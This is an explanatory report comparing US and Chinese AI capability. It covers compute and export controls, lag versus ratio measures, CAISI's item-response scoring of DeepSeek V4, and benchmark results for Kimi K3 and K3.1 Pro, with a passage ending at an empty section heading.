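# Which US–China AI gap matters for strategy

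## What "the gap" can mean

The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. Estimates of the gap between them often seem to contradict one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A few weeks later CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the best public American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, described Chinese companies whose competitors have ten times their computing power. All three can be right because they are based on different things: people's votes on chatbot answers, results on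 technical tests, and companies' spending.

### Models, chips and export controls

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text. A program running on chips repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Further training then rewards good answers and completed tasks. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the weights to calculate each answer without changing them. The computing power for training and inference is usually called "compute", and researchers count training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

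A developer pays for a training run once but pays for running the model every time someone uses it. JPMorganChase's survey of the rivalry, *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), points out that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more compute than building it. Developers also need compute to try out ideas, and Epoch AI found that most of their compute spending goes to such experiments.

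A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving math problems or fixing software bugs, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. The 2.7 percent figure comes instead from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum, and a model that was trained on the questions will score too high. Stanford HAI also cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2 percent to 42 percent.

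The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI (GLM), MiniMax and ByteDance. Most of the best American models are closed, so customers send requests to the developer's service and never hold the weights. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own chips. But OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have all released open-weight models too, and Alibaba has lately shown signs of moving toward closed ones. A developer can also keep its strongest model to itself. The public frontier therefore consists of the most capable models that outsiders can use, while the frontier proper includes models still inside the companies.

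American export controls act mainly on hardware. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, traces them through two administrations. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It also blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling China the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 and 2023 then restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the advanced tools for making them. Chinese factories therefore use older machines, which yield fewer working chips at a higher cost. But Chinese companies can still get around the controls. They have bought weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the rules, they can rent compute abroad, and smugglers have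 brought in restricted chips.

### Five things to count

Frontier capability is what the best models can do. Analysts count the tasks that models solve, often combine many benchmarks into a single score, and report the gap between US and Chinese models in points or months. This measure matters most to people who expect AI to become far more powerful soon. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, projected that if the present trend continued for two or three more years, AI would be able to do work that takes people months or years. On that view, the gap matters "because it changes who controls the future".

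Effective compute is a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and data. Raw compute has clear units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same total peak speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how much less compute a new method needs for the same result. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute but methods three times as efficient would have about three-tenths of its rival's effective compute. If the rival then adopted the same methods, the developer would fall back to a tenth.

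Two kinds of argument in Washington rely on compute. Anthropic, writing about AI leadership in 2028, argued that Chinese developers have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute is what limits their ability to keep up. On this view, compute helps the United States keep its lead in frontier models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats compute as an advantage in itself, even if Chinese models become just as good. If AI systems work like remote employees, the number an economy can employ depends on the chips available to run them, and RAND put the American advantage in compute at roughly ten to one.

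Diffusion is the spread of AI use through an economy. It has no standard unit. Surveys count the share of firms or workers who use AI, while other data track downloads of models or the tokens (fragments of words) that models process. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are less interested in building human-level AI than in using AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes this as a different theory of how a country comes to lead, through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration". The commission leaves open whether China chose the approach or adapted to a shortage of chips. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that counting use by country can mislead, because when American companies build on Chinese open-weight models, American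 diffusion figures rise partly because of Chinese work.

Military integration means putting AI into fielded systems, planning, training and doctrine, which takes more than access to a good model. An analyst could count contracts, military units that use a system, or the months between a model's release and its use in operations, but much of the evidence is secret and there is no common measure. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an expert argues that this gap matters because, once models are good enough, a three-month lead in quality can vanish if the other side is quicker to connect AI to its command systems and operational data. The Pentagon has adopted part of this reasoning. The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of moving imperfectly.

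Scientific output covers papers, citations and patents and, more loosely, researchers and notable models. These counts depend heavily on what the counter includes. Stanford HAI listed 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. People usually cite such figures as evidence about the future supply of ideas. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts America's ability to attract the most talented researchers with China's training of close to half of the world's top-tier researchers. Chan used the large Chinese presence at leading AI conferences to argue that Chinese developers both innovate and copy.

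Energy and finance, which JPMorganChase lists as separate dimensions of the contest, affect these five mostly through the compute that they make possible.

### Points, ratios and lags

Suppose that an American model scores 1,500 on some scale of ability and a Chinese model scores 1,460. The meaning of this 40-point difference depends on the scale. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so 40 points would raise the odds by about a quarter.

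One can also divide the first score by the second, which gives a lead of 2.7 percent. Stanford HAI calculated its figure this way. But ratios suit quantities with a true zero, such as chips, dollars or operations, and the zero on a scale of ability is arbitrary. If the scale's makers subtracted 1,000 from every score, the two models would be as far apart as before, but the lead would be 8.7 percent. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which compared several sources of scores, found leads of 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric.

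A lag measures the distance in capability as time. The backward-looking lag, such as CAISI's eight months, is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability, which nobody can observe until the follower gets there. The two are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did.

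A lag depends on the speed of progress, so it can stay the same while the other measures change. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month and the follower reaches each score eight months later. The difference is 80 points. If both speed up to 20 points a month, the lag stays at eight months but the difference grows to 160 points.

Ratios and lags come apart in a similar way. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year,

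lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(annual growth factor).

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold ratio corresponds to a lag of about two and a half years. If growth sped up to fivefold a year on both sides, the same ratio would correspond to a lag of only 1.4 years, though the follower would still have a tenth of the leader's computing power.

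### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount at a given date, such as the chips a country's companies own. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips they add in a year. The share of firms that use AI is a stock, and the number of papers published per year is a flow.

The absolute gap in compute between two countries can grow while the ratio between them shrinks. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and over a year the first adds 50 units and the second adds 10. The leader has added five times as much, and its advantage has grown from 90 units to 130. But the ratio has fallen from 10 to 7.5, because the follower's stock doubled while the leader's grew by half. The ratio rises only when the leader's stock grows by a larger percentage than the follower's.

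It is also hard to decide which country a stock of chips belongs to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one by location. Counting by ownership gives a different result, since American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad. Ownership also differs from use, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that much of the world's AI compute does not serve the top developers. A national total is therefore a loose upper limit on the compute a country could devote to its best models, unless its developers rent chips abroad.

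In terms of flows, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. This gap of more than twenty-five to one is between two companies. It doesn't measure the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China has other chipmakers and some access to foreign chips. The figure is most relevant to what would happen if China lost that access.

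### Goal, mechanism and time

Whether a gap matters depends on the goal, how the gap affects that goal, and how soon it must do so. In RAND's argument about AI employees, the goal is national power, and more chips mean more AI workers, who raise productivity. This effect builds up over years, so a tenfold lead in compute matters a lot and a few months' lead in models matters little. Someone who wants to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks before the rival can fix them has a much shorter deadline, so a few months with the better model might be enough.

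People disagree most about the deadline. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier companies expect progress to continue at a predictable rate as models grow. If so, superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work, could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt it. The first country to build such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, perhaps permanently. If it did, a lag of a few months at that moment could outweigh every other measure of the gap.

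Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects that picture. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will replicate whatever the leader builds, citing the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. The comparison supports the claim about replication better than the claim that there is no finish line. Four years is six times as long as the lag that CAISI measured, and the United States chose not to use its monopoly to stop others from building the bomb. Whether a short lead in AI could be decisive depends on what the leader could do, and would be willing to do, before others caught up.

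## The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4: how a lag in months is calculated

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and on May 1 it reported that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had put the lag at three to six months. The two estimates were made within a few weeks of each other, and most of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

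### From answers to a score

A student who gets 80 percent on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 60 percent on a hard exam. Item response theory (IRT), a method from psychological and educational testing, deals with this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the version it chose, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with

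probability of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), so a model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, whether the task is easy or hard. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. The models need not all have taken the same tests, which is useful because old benchmarks stop distinguishing between new models.

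CAISI fitted this formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then converted ability to its scale of points, on which an increase of 200 points triples the odds.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). The tripling is a rounded figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) equates 400 points with a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the ratio about 14.

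GPT-5.5's odds of success are twelve times V4's, but how much that raises the success rate depends on how often V4 already succeeds. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 58 percent of the time on one that V4 solves 10 percent of the time. If V4 already succeeds 95 percent of the time, there is almost no room for improvement, and few users would notice the difference.

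### From a score to a date

CAISI then asked when American models had reached V4's level. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, some eight months earlier. It also drew a straight trend line through the leading models of each country and found that the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. If the American trend is

score = a + b × date,

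then a Chinese model that scores s on date T has a lag of T − (s − a) ÷ b.

The statistical error in V4's score makes little difference to the lag. CAISI gave the score as 800, plus or minus 28. If GPT-5 was also near 800, the best American score rose by about 460 points in eight months, or a little under 60 points a month. An error of 28 points would then change the lag by about half a month. But this margin assumes the same suite of tests, and a different suite could move the score much further. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for CAISI's parent agency, recommend statistical models partly because such models can separate the sources of variation in benchmark results.

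The choice between matching single models and fitting a line can matter more. Suppose V4 had scored 999, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. Matching the two models would have given a lag of about two months. A straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would have given about four and a half months, because Opus 4.6 lies well below that line. The two-month figure would also have been too short if an earlier American model had already reached 999.

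scaling01 sets out the options. An analyst can take the American model just above the Chinese one, which underestimates the lag, or the one just below it, which overestimates it. The blogger prefers fitted trends because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing. The drawback is that the answer then depends on the type of curve, and a smooth curve hides sudden jumps. In the July assessment, CAISI started its trend lines at OpenAI's o1, the first of the frontier models that work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier starting point would have given different slopes.

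Release dates also affect the result. When a strong Chinese model comes out, the lag measured by the matching method drops at once, then grows by one day every day until the next such release. So an evaluation that follows a major Chinese release, as CAISI's did, tends to measure the lag near a low point.

A new American model has no such effect. If GPT-5.5 had scored 2,000 instead of 1,260, V4 would still have matched a model from eight months before, although its disadvantage in odds would have been enormous. A backward-looking lag doesn't measure how far ahead the leader has since moved. CAISI's May chart also included only publicly released models, so it left out any lead American companies held in unreleased ones.

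### How the choice of tests changes the answer

CAISI ran V4 on nine of its benchmarks. These are its scores for V4 and two American models, as percentages:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
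| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 beat the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking challenges), PortBench (rewriting a software tool in another programming language), and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). The mathematics results are weak evidence that V4 had caught up, because the tests are high school competition problems on which all three models score close to the maximum, so they could not reveal a large difference.

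Weighting the domains equally increases the influence of ARC-AGI-2. It was the only abstract reasoning test of the nine, so it could carry up to a fifth of the total weight, while the three mathematics contests shared a fifth among them. An analyst who weighted all nine tests equally would have found a smaller gap. Neither choice is wrong, because there is no correct weight for abstract reasoning relative to mathematics.

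The twelvefold difference in odds is hard to see in the table. On PortBench, scores of 78 and 44 percent correspond to odds that differ by a factor of only about 4.5. This is partly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and averaging over them shrinks the difference. Suppose a test has two tasks, and V4 has a 91 percent chance on one and a 9 percent chance on the other, for an average of 50 percent. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 99 and 55 percent, for an average of 77 percent. The odds calculated from the two averages would differ by a factor of only 3.4.

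Averaging cannot easily explain the near tie on SWE-Bench Verified, though, where the ratio is 1.5. CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that GPT-5.5 leads by the same factor on every task. But the lead in the table varies widely by subject, and the 460 points are a compromise between those leads.

DeepSeek's technical report used other tests. According to CAISI, the company's own results showed V4 to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result when checking its own setup, which is some evidence that DeepSeek did not inflate its scores. The two assessments differed mainly because CAISI included benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out.

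Developers in both countries tend to report higher scores than independent tests find. SPAR compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found that the self-reported ones were 5 percentage points higher on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The difference between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant. Comparing one country's self-reported scores with independent scores for the other therefore biases the gap in favor of the country whose scores are self-reported.

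CAISI's suite is also open to objections, because outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and have only limited access to the version of ARC-AGI-2 that it used. The argument for private tests is that developers cannot train on them, even by accident. Private tests also do not account for the whole gap. The largest difference in the table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI's July assessment describes CTF-Archive as public. However, this evidence is weakened by the fact that CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest of its score with IRT.

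According to a caption in the evaluation, CAISI committed to its overall suite beforehand and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". That rules out picking tests because V4 did badly on them, but it does not establish that the suite has the right mix of subjects. CAISI has changed the mix from one evaluation to the next.

CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 on eight benchmarks in four domains and gave no lag in months. Kimi scored 93 percent on one mathematics contest, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5, and 40 percent on a hacking test, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5. CAISI added ARC-AGI-2 when it assessed V4. By July, when it assessed GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

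CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That suggests a lag of about six months, down from about eight for V4. But the two Chinese models scored nearly the same on the eight tests used for both. GLM-5.2 was 7 points better on the hacking challenges, and the other seven scores were all within about 2 points, with V4 sometimes ahead. Some of the two-month difference may therefore reflect the change in test suite. The results also depend on the setup, since GLM-5.2's mathematics scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

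CAISI's cost comparison does not affect the lag, but it also depends on debatable choices. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. This comparison is fair for a customer who wants V4's level of ability at the lowest price. But a customer considering replacing GPT-5.5 with V4 would want to know how much money V4 saves and how many more tasks it fails, and CAISI's filter excluded that comparison.

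GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 overall, only 51 points below V4, so a small, cheap American model was already close to China's best.

### Epoch AI's seven-month average

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14 months. It averaged the lag over every day for which it had data, up to about December 2025, whereas CAISI estimated the lag as of spring 2026. Epoch AI's average is therefore not independent support for CAISI's eight months, although the two figures are close.

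The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose method *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. The ECI resembles IRT but works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. In simplified form,

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)).

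Nobody has to decide how much each domain counts, which scaling01 regards as an advantage over indexes with hand-picked weights. A collection with many mathematics tests will still produce an ability score that leans toward mathematics.

For each day, Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since the best American model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day. It treats models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023. That long initial delay raises the average. At the end of the series, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so by mid-December 2025 the lag was about eight months and increasing by one day each day.

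The individual scores are much less certain than a lag in whole months suggests. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2. It would have been ahead of GPT-5, the American leader at the time, which Epoch AI put at 150, if its score were at the top of that interval, and behind OpenAI's o3-mini, which was nearly eight months old, if it were at the bottom. Averaging over many days and models reduces some of this noise, but the latest lag is still imprecise.

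Researchers also disagree about whether one number can represent ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single ordering by difficulty fits both. It uses four ability scores instead of one. A model can be ahead on one axis and behind on another, as V4 was in mathematics and hacking respectively, so V4 may not closely resemble any earlier American model.

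*General capability*, a forum post, argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they are meant to measure, so an apparent acceleration could come from the tests and not from AI. It also argues that equal steps on such scales may not represent equal amounts of ability. This second problem affects a lag found by matching models less than it affects a difference in points. If parts of the scale were stretched or squeezed but the models stayed in the same order, V4 would still match the same predecessor. A lag calculated from a straight trend line is more vulnerable, because stretching parts of the scale would bend the line.

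### What the percentages measure

Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", based on a 2.7 percent difference in Arena ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero, and it also depends on which rating is the divisor. The same chapter gives the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model as both 3.3 and 3.4 percent. Dividing the 49-point difference by the higher rating gives 3.3 percent, and dividing it by the lower rating gives 3.4 percent.

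The 39 points themselves do mean something. With ratings like those in chess, the expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) = 0.56.

People would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside, which is a small advantage. But Anthropic led OpenAI on the same leaderboard by only 22 points, or about 53 wins in 100, so Arena voters barely distinguish the leading American companies from one another either. Most voters cannot easily check whether a long program works or an attack on a network would succeed, and V4 fell behind on those kinds of tasks. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by adapting to the platform.

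Press coverage has mixed the units. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" and contrasted this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores, while the newer one is a fraction of an Arena rating, so they can't be compared to show a trend. Other evidence does indicate that the gap has narrowed since 2023.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes another percentage measure of the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported in July that the gap had fallen from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent by October and attributed the decline to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September. The article does not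 define the percentage.

If such a figure compares average test scores, it has a natural zero, but it can still mislead as models approach the maximum score. Suppose the American model scores 90 percent and the Chinese model 81. The Chinese score is 10 percent lower, and the American model has about 2.1 times the odds of solving a task. A year later the scores are 98 and 95. The Chinese score is now only 3 percent lower, but the ratio of the odds has risen to 2.6, so the American lead has grown by CAISI's method.

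### The figures from late 2026

Estimates from autumn 2026 disagree as much as the earlier ones. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, who put the gap at two to three months, "roughly the equivalent of a single model generation". His estimate is an expert judgment without a published calculation. The same article quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, who considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

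Later that month the South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had come within 3 points of the best American model on a 0-to-100 index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the blogger scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the index's weight in July. The blogger considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability, and calculated a lag for Kimi K3 of about one and a half months from this index and about five from the ECI.

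The longest recent estimate appeared on November 27. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). This is an upper limit on what may happen, so it does not contradict a smaller lag in October. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 3 to 12 months, according to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). That range includes nearly all of these figures.

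For some decisions, the lag in a single ability is more useful than any of these. Anyone can download an open-weight model that can find and exploit software flaws, so companies and governments want to know how long they have to fix their systems after a closed model first shows that ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag directly by running 70 tests of specific hacking skills. It found that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier, *Import AI 465* reported in July (Clark, 2026). Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. V4 fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which roughly agrees with CAISI's estimate.

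GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and CAISI's July assessment also matched these two models on cyber capabilities. Separate tests by two institutes thus put the cyber lag at about four months, while CAISI's overall comparison suggested six. AISI found a somewhat longer lag on simulated networks, where a model must complete a long series of steps. Later in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. A defender who relied on the general eight-month figure could have had only half that time to prepare for some kinds of attack.

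## Kimi K3: comparing open Chinese models with closed American ones

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. That made it the largest open-weight model so far, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. K3 uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token.

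Many American observers took K3 as proof that China had caught up. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

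In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

### Where K3 matched the American models

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

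Independent testers also ranked K3 highly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, placing it third behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Running K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. K3 ranked first in Arena's comparisons of front-end code (code for the part of a website or app that users see), with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Fable 5. Under the Elo formula used in chess, that gap means voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's in about 57 of 100 comparisons.

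The 35 benchmarks covered a narrow range of subjects. Twenty-four tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. scaling01 pointed out that none tested hacking, biology, chemistry, very long documents or serious mathematics.

K3 was much weaker at mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent. Those models' odds of solving a problem were about 14 times K3's. K3 also scored lower on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

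UK AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness in hacking. They first gave K3 the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, each based on a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code it chooses on the target. K3 scored 32 percent, better than GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never reached the last stage. The most capable American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

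The institutes then tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished in six and seven. The institutes called these results preliminary, and the network had no defenders, so K3's one success is little evidence of how it would perform against well-protected companies. The comparison between models is more reliable because they were all tested on the same network.

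### Two lags for one model

scaling01 calculated K3's backward-looking lag on two scales. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3's 57 points fell between Opus 4.8, with 56, and Fable 5, with 60. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.8 49 days before K3 and Fable 5 37 days before, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months.

K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The score was based on an incomplete set of benchmarks that included FrontierMath and chess puzzles. It placed K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fable 5 scored 160 on the same index, with an interval that began at 158, so uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain K3's lower score.

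Someone who wants a model to build websites or prepare spreadsheets in July 2026 gives up little by choosing K3. The longer lag is a better guide to whether Moonshot could match OpenAI and Anthropic in every subject. scaling01 also fitted trend lines, which gave lags of 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 months on the second. Both are longer than the lags from matching K3 to single models, as expected for a measurement made on the day of a major Chinese release.

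According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. This suggests that K3 was not a turning point on that scale and that Chinese developers were progressing at the same rate as before. K3 surprised people mainly because they were looking at other tests.

### The same model on a new set of tests

On October 23 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its paid service. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by giving K3 much more of the training that rewards completed tasks. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. K3.1 Pro was closer to the top than any earlier open-weight model.

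Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. The gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader had grown from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

One possible reason is that 60 percent of the new index consists of tests with private questions or answers. If Moonshot had tuned its model to public tests, this change would have exposed it. K3.1 Pro's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, is some evidence against such tuning as the main explanation. The model took first place with 67 percent, slightly better than the 65.7 percent Moonshot had reported itself.

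The mix of subjects probably mattered more. Artificial Analysis gave science a quarter of the weight and dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which K3 had beaten Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders most on the new science tasks (34 percent against 63) and on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning (37 percent against 68). Moonshot's own table in July had already shown K3 about 10 points behind Fable 5 on the original exam, but the old index gave this weakness less weight.

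The gap grew again in November as American models improved. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model at 65, which is 19 points above K3.1 Pro. The gap had been 3 points about a month earlier. Of the 16 points added, nine came from a change of tests and seven from better American models.

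### Country and access

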